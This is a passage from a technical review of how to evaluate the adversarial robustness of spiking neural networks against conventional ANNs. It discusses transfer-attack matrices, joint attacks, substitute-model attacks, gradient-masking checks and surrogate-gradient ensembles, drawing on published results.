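| 0.5 | 91.7 | 93.6 |
| 0.9 | 89.9 | 94.4 |
| 1.0 (no leak) | 86.3 | 93.7 |

With STBP, the attack success rate is about five points lower for the neuron without a leak than for the one with the strongest leak. With RGA, the three success rates differ by less than a point. Most of the apparent effect of the leak therefore came from the choice of attack.

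Bu and colleagues concluded that SNNs made of LIF neurons have no robustness advantage over ANNs. Their results support this for undefended VGG-11 networks. They do not show that the SNNs were less robust than the ANN, because the SNNs faced the better of two gradient estimators while the ANN faced one single-step attack. That attack also needed an estimated gradient because of the ANN's rounding, so it could have fallen further short of the strongest possible attack than the attacks on the SNNs did. A stronger attack at the same perturbation limit wouldn't show which network is more robust, since five-step PGD fooled the SNNs on almost every image and would probably do the same to an undefended ANN. The comparison would need smaller perturbations or adversarially trained networks.

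### The missing ANN baseline

The stronger attacks prove that earlier tests overestimated the robustness of these SNNs. Showing that an SNN is less robust than a matched ANN would also require the ANN's robust accuracy under an equally thorough attack, and Wang and colleagues tested no ANNs. Their 11.6% is not directly comparable to the 47% that Uesato and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained ANN at the same limit on CIFAR-10, because the networks differ in architecture and training. The SNN's weak adversarial training could account for much of the gap.

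Xu and colleagues' transfer experiments include white-box attacks on undefended ANNs. The best of four attacks fooled a VGG-16 ANN on 83.9% of correctly classified images and the directly trained VGG-16 SNN on 89.9%. However, an undefended ANN normally loses almost all its accuracy at this perturbation limit, as Sharmin and colleagues' VGG5 did. The attack on the VGG-16 ANN was therefore probably too weak, so the higher success rate against the SNN is poor evidence that the SNN was easier to fool.

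*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* comes closer to an even comparison. It compares ANNs and SNNs under 20-step PGD, then repeats the attack on the SNNs with an ensemble of surrogates. The paper calls the ensemble a better basis for comparison, but still not equivalent to the attack on the ANN. For one SNN trained with RAT, the full FGSM ensemble lowered accuracy to 32.8%, from 36.9% under the strongest single version. The ensemble did not include RGA, which the paper leaves for future work, or ASSG, which did not yet exist.

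The closest match is the sparse VGG-16 pair from Schmolli and colleagues, in which the SNN led the ANN by 1.8 points at 8/255. The attack on the SNN used an ensemble of surrogates but not ASSG. If it overestimated the SNN's robust accuracy by two points more than the ANN's was overestimated, the ANN was the more robust of the two. Wang and colleagues' results make a difference of that size plausible but don't establish it for this pair, because their baseline attack used a single surrogate and they tested other networks.

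Schmolli and colleagues regard the gradient-free Square Attack as a fairer test because it runs identically on both networks. Their SNN held up better than the ANN when the attack could make many queries. This is useful evidence for the SNN's robustness because the attack does not use the surrogate gradient. Still, the same random search could miss more adversarial examples on one network than on the other.

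## Choosing source models for a transfer comparison

White-box results on SNNs depend heavily on the gradient estimator. A transfer attack can avoid the SNN's gradient, but its result depends just as heavily on the source model. In one set of tests, the same ANN misclassified 82% of the perturbed images from one source and 6% of those from another. Depending on the source, a comparable SNN looked either 15 percentage points more robust than this ANN or no more robust.

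### The transfer matrix

Suppose a tester has several trained networks and runs the same attack on each. Let $A_i(x)$ be the perturbed version of image $x$ that the attack produces on network $i$, and let $C_j$ be the class that network $j$ chooses. The transfer rate from source $i$ to target $j$ is

$$T_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C_j(A_i(x_k)) \neq y_k\,\big],$$

where $y_k$ is the correct class and the bracket counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Both networks classify all $n$ images correctly before the attack. $T_{ij}$ is therefore an attack success rate on correctly classified images, and a low value favors the target.

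The full matrix has one row for each source and one column for each target. The transfer protocol compares an ANN and an SNN within a row, so both receive perturbations from the same source. A column shows how much one target's result depends on the source. The diagonal entries are white-box success rates, because there each network is its own source.

### What makes a perturbation transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, name three influences: the size of the target's input gradients, the alignment between the gradients of the source and the target, and the variance of the source's loss. The first two follow from treating the target's loss as a straight line for small perturbations. If FGSM computes a perturbation on source $i$, the loss of target $j$ rises by about

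$$\Delta L_j \approx \epsilon\,\lVert \nabla L_j \rVert_1\, a_{ij}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L_i)\cdot \nabla L_j}{\lVert \nabla L_j \rVert_1}.$$

Here $\lVert \nabla L_j \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes of the target's loss with respect to each pixel value. It measures the target's own vulnerability, because $\epsilon$ times this sum is the most a perturbation within the limit could raise a linear loss. The alignment $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel value, about 0 if the signs are unrelated, and −1 if they are always opposite.

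The variance of the source's loss, meaning how much it changes with the training data, affects how well an attack transfers. A complex network can have an irregular loss surface with small peaks that depend on the data it was trained on. An attack that reaches one of these peaks fools the source but may fail even on the same type of network trained on other data. Simpler or more strongly regularized sources tend to have smoother losses, so their perturbations often transfer better.

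Demontis and colleagues confirmed these influences on two-class problems with handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, using models from logistic regression to convolutional networks. They did not test SNNs, whose gradients in the formula are only estimates. A tester can still use forward passes to measure the actual rise in an SNN's loss, but cannot cleanly separate the effects of gradient size and alignment.

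### One perturbation, two equally vulnerable targets

A linear example with four pixels shows the effect of alignment. The source is a second ANN, and the table gives the slope of each network's loss for each pixel.

| Invented example | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum of absolute slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANN source | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 7 |
| ANN target | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
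| SNN target | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 5 |

FGSM on the source raises pixels 1 and 3 by $\epsilon$ and lowers pixels 2 and 4 by $\epsilon$. The ANN target's slopes have the same signs as the source's, so all four changes increase its loss, by $5\epsilon$ in total. For the SNN target, the changes to pixels 2 and 3 reduce the loss, so the total increase is only $(2-1-1+1)\epsilon = \epsilon$. The alignment is 1 for the ANN and 0.2 for the SNN.

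If each target makes an error once its loss rises by 0.1, a limit of 8/255 is enough to fool the ANN, whose loss rises by 0.157, but not the SNN, whose loss rises by 0.031. Yet the two are equally vulnerable, because an attack using the SNN's own slopes would also raise its loss by $5\epsilon$ and fool it. If the SNN were the source, the perturbation would raise the ANN's loss by only $\epsilon$, and the ANN would look more robust.

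A real difference in robustness can produce the same numbers. If an SNN's slopes had the same signs as the ANN's but were a fifth as large, the ANN source's perturbation would also raise the SNN's loss by only $1\epsilon$. No attack within the limit could raise it further, so the low transfer rate would reflect real robustness. A single row of the transfer matrix is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

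### Is a common adversary fair?

The Purdue group preferred its 2020 transfer results because both targets received the same images. But its main tests used an ANN source with the same layers as the ANN target, so the SNN may have done better only because it differed more from the source, as in the linear example.

Using ANNs as source models is still reasonable, however. Demontis and colleagues regard an attacker who cannot query the target as the most realistic case. This attacker doesn't know the target's type or training data, and trains a source model on similar data. Most such attackers would probably use an ANN, because ANNs are far more common and easier to train. If an SNN makes fewer errors on the images these attackers produce, its users benefit, whatever the reason.

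This defense supports a narrower claim about attackers who have only ANNs. It also requires several kinds of source ANN, since an attacker has no reason to use the same architecture as the ANN in the comparison. The benefit may not last, because an attacker who learns that the target is an SNN can train an SNN as the source.

### Twelve networks as sources and targets

Xu and colleagues measured a 12-by-12 transfer matrix on CIFAR-10 for six SNNs, three conventional convolutional ANNs and three vision transformers, with a perturbation limit of 0.031. For each pair, they took 1,000 images, ran FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and a momentum attack on the source network, and kept the highest of the four transfer rates. They used the arctangent surrogate gradient for the SNN sources.

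The highest transfer rate was 99.1%, from a ResNet-20 ANN to a ten-step SNN that had started from the ANN's weights. The ANN misclassified 98.3% of the images crafted on it, so the SNN inherited nearly all of its weaknesses. At the other extreme, a directly trained SEW-ResNet misclassified only 8.1% of the images from ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer. A white-box attack fooled the same SEW-ResNet on 92.0% of images, so the low transfer rate doesn't show that it is robust.

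The matrix also lets us compare the VGG-16 ANN and the directly trained VGG-16 SNN as targets, which the paper does not emphasize. Their clean accuracies are 91.9% and 89.2%, respectively. In the next table, all rates are in percent, and a positive difference means that the SNN looks more robust.

| Source | Success on the source | ANN target | SNN target | ANN minus SNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 ANN | 98.3 | 82.2 | 67.2 | +15.0 |
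| VGG-16 SNN started from the ANN target's weights | 57.6 | 73.7 | 42.4 | +31.3 |
| ResNet SNN started from ANN weights | 68.4 | 41.6 | 38.8 | +2.8 |
| SEW-ResNet SNN, directly trained | 92.0 | 19.6 | 19.3 | +0.3 |
| ViT-B-32 transformer | 100.0 | 13.0 | 14.4 | −1.4 |
| ViT-L-16 transformer | 99.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 | −0.1 |
| BiT-101x3, a large convolutional ANN | 100.0 | 6.1 | 7.3 | −1.2 |

With the ResNet-20 ANN as the source, the SNN leads by 15 points. With either transformer or the large convolutional ANN as the source, the targets differ by only one or two points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images. A paper that used only ResNet-20 could report that SNNs are more robust, while one that used only ViT-L-16 would find no difference.

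The SNN target's largest lead over the ANN target occurs with an SNN source. That source started from the ANN target's weights, so it resembles the ANN more closely than it resembles the directly trained SNN. Shared weights mattered more here than shared spiking neurons. Counting this source as an SNN would make a comparison look balanced when it strongly favors the SNN target.

The source models that affect the two targets most evenly also produce the weakest attacks. Both targets kept about 90% accuracy on adversarial images made with ViT-L-16, which is little guide to their accuracy under a stronger attack. Choosing a source that is equally unlike both targets therefore removes much of the bias, but the attack still succeeds far less often than a stronger one would. Xu and colleagues suggest that images made with BiT-101x3 transferred poorly to SNNs because that model was pretrained on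 a much larger dataset and used a different image size.

They also conclude that directly trained SNNs and convolutional ANNs have low transferability. This holds for the SEW-ResNet but not for the directly trained VGG-16, which misclassified 65.4% of the images from the VGG-16 ANN and 67.2% from ResNet-20. The SEW-ResNet also differed from the other SNNs, as images from the directly trained VGG-16 SNN fooled it only 15.3% of the time, about as often as images from the VGG-16 ANN (14.4%).

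Some diagonal entries look unreliable. The white-box attack on the ten-step VGG-16 SNN with ANN weights succeeded on 57.6% of images, although Auto-PGD with the same surrogate and limit reached 94.1% on this type of SNN in a separate test by the same group. Images crafted on the five-step version fooled the ten-step version 96.8% of the time but the five-step version only 60.1% of the time. A poor gradient alone doesn't explain this gap, because it should weaken the images against both networks.

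### An attacker who targets both networks

Low transfer rates might suggest that a system could protect itself by running an ANN and an SNN side by side. Xu and colleagues tested this idea with MDSE, their attack that chooses among several surrogate gradients. MDSE can also combine the gradients of several networks. At each step it moves the image according to

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_m w_m \odot g_m\Big)\Big),$$

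where $g_m$ is the gradient from network $m$ and $w_m$ holds a separate weight for each pixel value. For vision transformers, MDSE also multiplies the gradient by a map of the image areas that receive the most attention. After each step, it adjusts the weights to reduce the margin by which the correct class still leads.

The linear example shows why combining gradients works. The slopes of the ANN and SNN targets add up to 4, 0, 0 and −2, so the joint attack raises pixel 1, lowers pixel 4 and leaves the other two alone. This increases both losses by $3\epsilon$. A perturbation based on one target alone increases that target's loss by $5\epsilon$ and the other's by $1\epsilon$. If each network makes an error once its loss has increased by $2.5\epsilon$, only the joint attack fools both.

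Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the same image fooled both networks. If fooling either one were enough, a single weak network could bring the success rate close to 100%. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent. The single-network column shows the best result from three attacks that used one network's gradient at a time. SAGA is an older joint attack, which they ran with the two networks weighted equally throughout.

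| Pair | Single network | SAGA | MDSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 and SEW-ResNet SNN | 12.5 | 23.9 | 96.8 |
| VGG-16 ANN and SEW-ResNet SNN | 18.5 | 26.6 | 90.4 |
| VGG-16 ANN and directly trained VGG-16 SNN | 75.8 | 81.4 | 99.5 |
| VGG-16 ANN and ten-step SNN started from its weights | 90.7 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| SEW-ResNet SNN and ten-step VGG-16 SNN with ANN weights | 15.3 | 18.4 | 73.4 |

Images crafted on ViT-L-16 alone fooled the SEW-ResNet, an SNN, only 8.1% of the time, but the joint attack found images that fooled both networks in 96.8% of cases. Their different weaknesses therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker with access to both. The joint result also means that each network's true robust accuracy is at most 3.2% on the test images, all of which both had classified correctly.

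Much of the gain comes from attacking both networks together rather than from MDSE's other features. For the VGG-16 ANN and the SEW-ResNet, a simpler joint attack with momentum and random image transformations reached 86.6% in 40 steps, compared with 90.4% for MDSE. The same attack on a single network reached 23.3%. A joint attack can therefore be useful even without MDSE.

Pairs of adversarially trained SNNs were harder to fool. With single-network attacks, at most 8.6% of images fooled both the TIC network and the SNN trained with diffusion images, and MDSE raised this to 25.4%. Auto-PGD fooled the TIC network every time when it attacked that network alone, so a stronger joint attack might well fool both networks more often.

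### Retimed events

Yu and colleagues tested whether their timing attack on event-camera recordings transfers between SNNs. They moved events in the recordings to fool a VGG-style SNN, then fed the altered recordings to a spiking ResNet18 and a SpikingResformer, which combines residual and transformer designs. The attack transferred to both, but more successfully to ResNet18, which they attribute to ResNet18 being convolutional like the source model.

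All three networks are directly trained SNNs, so the difference comes from their architectures, not from a difference between ANNs and SNNs. Adding an ANN target with wider time bins could remove part of the attack's effect. If the target's bins are twice as wide as the source's, about half of all one-bin moves leave the event in the same target bin and have no effect.

### Sources trained by querying the target

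An attacker who can query a network may train a source to imitate it. In Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, this substitute model is an ANN that learns from the target's answers:

1. Start with ten images from each class and ask the target to classify them.
2. Train the substitute on these images and answers.
3. Make altered versions of the images, in most cases using the substitute's gradient, and ask the target to classify those.
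4. Repeat for up to ten rounds or 102,400 queries.
5. Craft adversarial images on the finished substitute and feed them to the target.

Moshruba and Parsa compared an ANN target with a Poisson-encoded SNN target that ran for ten time steps. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and made new queries in four ways. Papernot alters images with a single gradient step, N I-FGSM takes several small steps, T-RND I-FGSM pushes images towards random classes, and COLOR shifts brightness or color without using a gradient. The table gives the percentage of test images, including those the target had already misclassified, for which an untargeted perturbation changed the target's answer.

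| Query method | MNIST, ANN | MNIST, SNN | Fashion-MNIST, ANN | Fashion-MNIST, SNN | CIFAR-10, ANN | CIFAR-10, SNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 52.7 | 24.5 | 84.0 | 54.4 | 43.7 | 30.6 |
| N I-FGSM | 12.0 | 34.2 | 73.3 | 54.0 | 46.7 | 30.1 |
| T-RND I-FGSM | 71.2 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 77.9 | 50.5 | 40.5 |
| COLOR | 25.2 | 34.6 | 63.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 40.8 |

The SNN's rate was clearly lower in nine of the twelve settings, about equal in one and higher in two. But the choice of substitutes favored the SNN, because every substitute was an ANN with exactly the same architecture as the ANN target. The perturbation limit was also 64/255, far larger than usual. The SNN had spiking neurons only in its last two layers, and its convolutional layers used ReLUs.

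For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attacks that generated queries could lower pixel values below zero. The ANN processed these values, while the SNN's encoder raised them to zero. If the final adversarial images had the same range, the SNN received weaker perturbations, which would lower its transfer rates. On CIFAR-10, though, random encoding inflated the SNN's rates. The SNN gave its most likely answer to a clean test image only 80.9% of the time on average, so two queries with the same clean image would give different answers at least 19% of the time. The measure counts such changes as successful transfer.

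Randomness also gives the attacker noisy labels for training the substitute. To reduce this noise, Moshruba and Parsa queried the MNIST SNN five times with each image and kept the most common answer. If an SNN gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, the majority answer from five queries is the more likely one 84% of the time. Moshruba and Parsa kept the total at 102,400 queries, so the attacker could label only a fifth as many images.

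With majority voting over repeated queries, the Papernot attack's transfer rate to the SNN rose from 24.5% to 63.6%, higher than the ANN's 52.7%. Targeted transfer, which requires the target to choose one particular wrong class, rose from 1.9% to 12.0%, compared with 11.4% for the ANN. The SNN's advantage in this setting therefore came mostly from noisy labels. The test covered only one query method on MNIST, so it doesn't explain why the SNN had a lower rate in the other eight settings. Testing an SNN with direct encoding would help explain those, since it gives the same answer every time it sees the same input.

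### Running the comparison

These results suggest the following procedure.

1. **Decide which attacker the test represents.** ANN sources alone are enough only for a claim about attackers who have no SNNs.
2. **Choose several sources from each family.** Include a separately trained network with each target's layout, and at least one other layout per family. Treat networks that share weights with a target as a separate category.
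3. **Train each source and target with several random seeds.** Moshruba and Parsa repeated their attacks with three seeds but kept the same trained targets, so their averages don't reveal how much the targets vary.
4. **Use one set of images for the whole matrix.** All the sources and targets should classify these images correctly. For Poisson-encoded SNNs, check this over several draws. Report what share of the test set remains, because the selection removes harder images.
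5. **Bring the attack to about the same success rate on every source.** In the matrix from Xu and colleagues, white-box success ranged from 48.7% to 100%. A source that the attack rarely fools may produce weak transfer images, so give it more steps or a better gradient estimator.
6. **Use attacks designed to transfer.** Add momentum, random image transformations, several starting points and joint attacks on several sources.
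7. **Report every source separately, then the worst source for each target.** Also report the share of images that fool the target with at least one source.

A weak source weakens the attack on both targets if they receive the same images, though not always equally. The worst-source comparison is more sensitive to unequal attacks because the worst source for the ANN may differ from the worst one for the SNN. Sources with matching success rates can still be unequal. Demontis and colleagues point out that images the source misclassifies with high confidence transfer better than images just past the decision boundary. The attack should therefore keep raising the loss after the first error, up to the full perturbation limit.

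The strongest white-box attack can be a poor choice for transfer. Xu and colleagues attacked two ImageNet networks, a VGG-16 ANN and a SEW-ResNet SNN, using one network at a time to craft the adversarial images. The same image fooled both networks in 83.6% of cases with the momentum iterative method (MIM), 70.8% with PGD and 37.4% with Auto-PGD. MIM accumulates momentum, as SA-PGD does, and steps in the direction of the momentum's sign. Momentum did not help on every pair, so a tester should run several attacks and keep the best result for each source and target.

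### When each family resists the other's attacks

The hypothetical matrix below gives transfer rates in percent and shows how the choice of source model can determine the result. Each source is a separately trained network with the same layout as the target in its own family.

| Invented example | ANN target | SNN target |
|---|---|---|
| ANN source | 70 | 35 |
| SNN source | 30 | 60 |
| Average | 50 | 47.5 |

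A tester using only the ANN source would find the SNN 35 points more robust, while one using only the SNN source would find the ANN 30 points more robust. Averaged over both sources, the targets differ by just 2.5 points. Whether source and target belong to the same family matters far more, since images transfer at an average rate of 65% within a family and 32.5% between families.

The strongest source for each target comes from its own family, fooling the ANN on 70% of images and the SNN on 60%. Combining the sources means counting an image as an error if either source fools the target on it. Suppose there are 1,000 test images. The ANN source fools the ANN target on 700 images and the SNN source fools it on 300, with 240 in both groups, so the target misclassifies 760 images and its accuracy is 24%. For the SNN target, the ANN source succeeds on 350 images and the SNN source on 600, with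 250 in both groups, so the target misclassifies 700 images and its accuracy is 30%.

This six-point lead could still come from a weak attack on the SNN source. Suppose that attack fools its own source on 80% of images, while the attack on the ANN source succeeds on 98%. A better gradient estimator might raise the SNN source's transfer rates from 30% to 34% for the ANN target and from 60% to 72% for the SNN target. The SNN target's worst rate would then be 72%, above the ANN target's 70%, and the worst-source ranking would reverse.

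## Testing whether a white-box result can be trusted

A white-box attack on an SNN can fail because the network is robust or because gradient masking hides nearby adversarial examples. Transfer results can help tell these apart. If images crafted on another network fool the SNN more often than images crafted on the SNN itself, the white-box attack missed perturbations it should have found. This comparison is one of five common checks for gradient masking, which originate in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and have been used in papers on SNNs since at least 2021.

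### The five usual checks

Most of these checks compare an attack with a simpler or more restricted one that it ought to beat.

| Check | Why a working attack passes | How a poor attack can pass too |
|---|---|---|
| PGD does more damage than FGSM | PGD computes a new gradient after each step | Both use the same poor gradient, and PGD gets more out of it |
| White-box attacks do more damage than transfer attacks | An attacker with full access could also use the transferred images | The source is unlike the target, so the transfer attack is even weaker |
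| Success grows with the perturbation limit | A larger limit allows every smaller perturbation as well | Success grows, but from a level that is far too low |
| Success approaches 100% without a limit | The attacker can turn the image into a picture of another class | At very large limits, crude changes are enough |
| Random search finds no adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses | Gradients are a much better guide than chance | Random changes rarely fool any network |

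The checks catch badly broken attacks. For example, Bu and colleagues' PGD attack on a Poisson-encoded SNN did less damage than FGSM, and Xu and colleagues' attack with the fast sigmoid did hardly any more damage when the limit was raised fivefold.

However, an attack can lose most of its strength and still pass these tests. Suppose a neuron sums 3,072 pixel values with weights of equal size $m$. With the correct gradient signs, FGSM shifts the sum by $3072\,\epsilon m$. If masking gives 40% of the pixel changes the wrong sign, the shift falls to a fifth of that, or about $614\,\epsilon m$. Random signs typically shift the sum by only $\sqrt{3072}\,\epsilon m$, or about $55\,\epsilon m$, so the damaged attack is still 11 times as strong as random noise. Its shift also still grows in proportion to $\epsilon$, and random search would find almost no adversarial examples that it misses.

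### A defense that passes all five

Jiang and colleagues applied the checks to MPD-SGR, their training penalty that moves membrane potentials out of the surrogate's range. This is a good test case because the penalty might weaken the attack without making the network more robust. They report that MPD-SGR passed all five checks, both with backpropagation through time using the training surrogate and with the rate-based BPTR.

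Some of these passed checks are stronger evidence than others. PGD lowered the accuracy of a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 to 20.6%, much further than FGSM, which left it at 47.6%. Transfer attacks lowered accuracy less than white-box attacks, but their images came from an SNN trained without the penalty. Images from a second SNN trained with the penalty would have been a harder test because that network would have been more similar to the target.

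As the perturbation limit grew, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing on CIFAR-10. An attacker could achieve that without any gradient by replacing every image with noise. A working attack with no perturbation limit should reduce accuracy to nearly zero.

Jiang and colleagues did not run the random-search check. They quote Kundu and Pedram, who developed the HIRE training method, as saying that this check can fail only if gradient attacks find no adversarial examples. But a gradient attack can succeed on some images and miss adversarial examples near others. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-100 images. Uniform noise of up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 64.2%. This test measures tolerance to ordinary noise and is weak evidence of how the network would handle an attacker's best perturbation.

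The MPD-SGR results also show how much the gradient estimator matters on a network that passes the checks. On CIFAR-100, the MPD-SGR network kept 34.5% accuracy under FGSM with the training surrogate and 21.3% with BPTR. Under seven-step PGD, the training surrogate gave the stronger attack, leaving 9.0% accuracy compared with 16.7% for BPTR. MPD-SGR may well make SNNs more robust, since an SNN without the penalty kept only 0.3% under the same PGD attack. But the five checks can't show how much of the gain would remain under a better attack.

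### An ensemble for every image

In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, Özdenizci and Legenstein argue that the five checks are not enough for SNNs. Their own networks pass all five, but they also attack each image with 19 gradient estimators:

- the triangular surrogate with five widths
- the rectangular surrogate with five widths
- an exponential surrogate with six combinations of height and steepness
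- BPTR
- the straight-through estimate, which sets the slope of every spiking neuron to 1
- a conversion-based estimate, which uses the slope of a ReLU in the backward pass

The network gets credit for an image only if it withstands every version. With $x_i^{(k)}$ as the perturbed image from estimator $k$, and $C$ as the network's answer, robust accuracy under the ensemble is

$$A_{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_k\ \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i^{(k)}) = y_i\big].$$

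Accuracy under an ensemble of estimators can't be higher than accuracy under the best single estimator, and it is lower whenever other estimators succeed on images that the best one misses. Özdenizci and Legenstein measured the difference with FGSM at 8/255 on VGG-11 SNNs trained for CIFAR-10. One SNN, initialized from an ANN with standard adversarial training, kept 53.6% accuracy when the attack used the surrogate gradient used in training, 39.3% under the best single estimator and 33.9% under the ensemble.

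As in Xu and colleagues' tests, no estimator gave the strongest attack on every SNN. Attacks using the narrowest triangular estimator barely affected an SNN trained with RAT, lowering its accuracy from 90.7% on clean images to 90.2%. But the same estimator gave the strongest attack of the 19 on an SNN converted from an ANN trained with MART, a method that puts more weight on misclassified images.

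The RAT network also shows that the five checks can miss an overestimate of robustness. According to Özdenizci and Legenstein, the original RAT study used only those checks to test for gradient masking. The study reported 21.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD. Özdenizci and Legenstein reproduced this figure with the training surrogate, but their ensemble lowered it to 13.5% with the same number of steps.

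### How a weak attack passes the transfer check

Özdenizci and Legenstein also ran transfer attacks on each SNN from two source models, the ANN that had supplied its starting weights and a second SNN converted from that ANN and fine-tuned with a different random seed. The table gives accuracy in percent under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The first column describes how the original ANN was trained, and all columns after the second refer to the SNN.

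| Dataset and ANN training | ANN, white-box | SNN, training surrogate | SNN, images from the ANN | SNN, images from the other SNN | SNN, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 21.2 | 37.4 | 29.8 | 42.3 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 32.9 | 62.0 | 38.2 | 52.3 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 27.5 | 49.9 | 32.3 | 41.8 | 17.8 |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial | 9.5 | 12.6 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 7.6 |
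| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 10.7 | 13.0 | 27.2 | 11.9 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 14.7 | 14.3 | 28.0 | 13.4 | 8.9 |

In the first row, the white-box attack with the training surrogate left 37.4% accuracy, and images transferred from the other SNN left 42.3%. A tester with only that transfer source would record a pass, because the white-box attack left the lower accuracy. But the ensemble left 13.2%, so the white-box attack fell short by at least 24 points, and the transfer attack by even more.

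The same happens on CIFAR-100 with the ANN as the only source. The white-box attack beat the transfer attack by about 13 points in each row, yet the ensemble still found adversarial examples for another 5% of test images. The ANN source alone would have exposed the weak attack in three of the six rows, and the SNN source alone in five. Using both exposes it in all six, so the transfer check is much more useful with several sources.

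These transfer tests were unusually demanding, though, because both sources were closely related to the target and the images from the other SNN came from the full ensemble. Images from a separately trained source would probably transfer less well, so more weak white-box attacks would pass the test.

The choice of attack also changes the comparison with the ANN. With the training surrogate, the SNN looks more robust than the ANN in five of the six rows. Under the ensemble, it is less robust in all six, by 2 to 13 points. The SNN faced 19 attempts per image and the ANN only one, so the extra attempts could explain part of this reversal. But the three CIFAR-10 ANNs also kept more accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of four attacks (16.6%, 27.6% and 22.0%), than the corresponding SNNs kept under the strongest ensemble attack (9.2%, 16.1% and 13.1%).

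### Stronger checks

A tester can plot the loss against the number of iterations and continue the attack until the loss stops rising. A flat curve alone proves little, because an attack with a useless gradient produces one from the start. The curves for several estimators and search methods should also level off at similar heights. In Özdenizci and Legenstein's tests on the first SNN in the table, doubling the PGD steps from 20 to 40 lowered accuracy only from 13.2% to 12.7%, which looks like convergence. But Auto-PGD with the same ensemble lowered it to 10.1%, and a version that aimed at each wrong class in turn lowered it to 9.2%.

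Gradient-free attacks avoid the estimator. Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if it brings the network closer to an error, then repeats this thousands of times. It is far more effective than drawing independent random perturbations, because each step builds on the last. If it succeeds on images where PGD failed, PGD was too weak. This happened with one of Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained SNNs.

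A gradient-free attack that finds nothing new is much weaker evidence. After 5,000 queries, Square Attack left the first SNN in the table with 50.2% accuracy, apparently at the same limit of 8/255, whereas PGD with the training surrogate left it with 37.4%. PGD would therefore have passed this check, even though it overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least 24 points.

Square Attack also ranked the two networks in the opposite order from the ensemble PGD attack. It left the matching ANN with 33.0% accuracy, 17 points below the SNN, whereas the SNN was 8 points behind under the ensemble. One possible reason is that small input changes often don't change an SNN's spikes, so they give the search no information.

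The next check is to transfer adversarial images to the SNN from a twin, a differentiable network with the same or nearly the same weights. For a converted SNN, the twin can be the original ANN. For a directly trained SNN, the tester can keep the weights and time steps but replace the step function with a steep sigmoid in both the forward and backward passes. This smoothed twin has exact gradients, and the tester can make the sigmoid steeper during the attack to bring the twin closer to the SNN. The twin should agree with the SNN on most clean images, or its adversarial examples may be a poor test of the SNN.

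The ANN from which an SNN was converted becomes a less useful source of transfer attacks as fine-tuning moves the SNN away from it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images made with the ANN did more damage to the three adversarially trained SNNs than images made with another SNN, but on CIFAR-100 they did much less. Özdenizci and Legenstein suggest that this is because they fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 SNNs with a weaker robustness penalty.

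Finally, Carlini and colleagues advise adapting the attack to the defense. For MPD-SGR, this means trying surrogates with, for instance, two and four times the original reach, or one that adapts to each neuron. For Poisson encoding, it means averaging over many random draws. An adaptive attack can also change the loss function, the starting point or the number of steps. The network with parallel spiking neurons shows why adaptation is needed, since it looked the most robust of five until an attack suited to its neurons made it the least robust.

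### Do sparse gradients protect a network?

White-box results are hardest to test when the supposed source of robustness is a property of the gradient. In *Accuracy-Robustness Trade Off via Spiking Neural Network Gradient Sparsity Trail*, Luu (2025) found that undefended SEW-ResNets, a type of spiking residual network, withstood attacks surprisingly well. A 50-layer SEW-ResNet kept 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 22.7% for a network trained with RAT, but its clean accuracy was much lower (73.3% against 92.7%). Luu attributes the robustness to sparse input gradients.

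The theoretical argument compares adversarial perturbations with random noise. Let $g$ be the gradient of the correct class's score. For a score that changes linearly, the worst perturbation changes it by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$. Uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has variance $\epsilon^2/3$, so it changes the score by a mean square of $\epsilon^2\lVert g\rVert_2^2/3$. The ratio of the squared changes is

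$$3\,\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1^2}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}, \qquad \text{which lies between } 3 \text{ and } 3\lVert g\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert g\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero slopes. Fewer nonzero slopes therefore limit how much better an attacker can do than random noise.

Luu concludes that adversarial vulnerability grows with the number of nonzero slopes, but the bound supports only a weaker claim. It limits a ratio, so a network with sparse gradients could still be vulnerable if it is sensitive to noise. The limit also shrinks slowly as more slopes become zero. If 38% of them were zero, the largest possible advantage over noise, measured as a change in the score, would fall by only 21%. Most importantly, Luu treats the surrogate gradient as the gradient of the SNN, but a zero in the surrogate gradient doesn't prove that changing the pixel has no effect.

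Luu identifies max pooling as a main source of the zeros. Max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window. With ordinary activations, the zeros for the other values are correct, because small changes to those values don't affect the output. Binary spikes, however, often tie. When all four neurons in a window are silent, a spike from any of them would change the output from 0 to 1, but standard software sends the gradient to only one, so the attack ignores three neurons it could have used.

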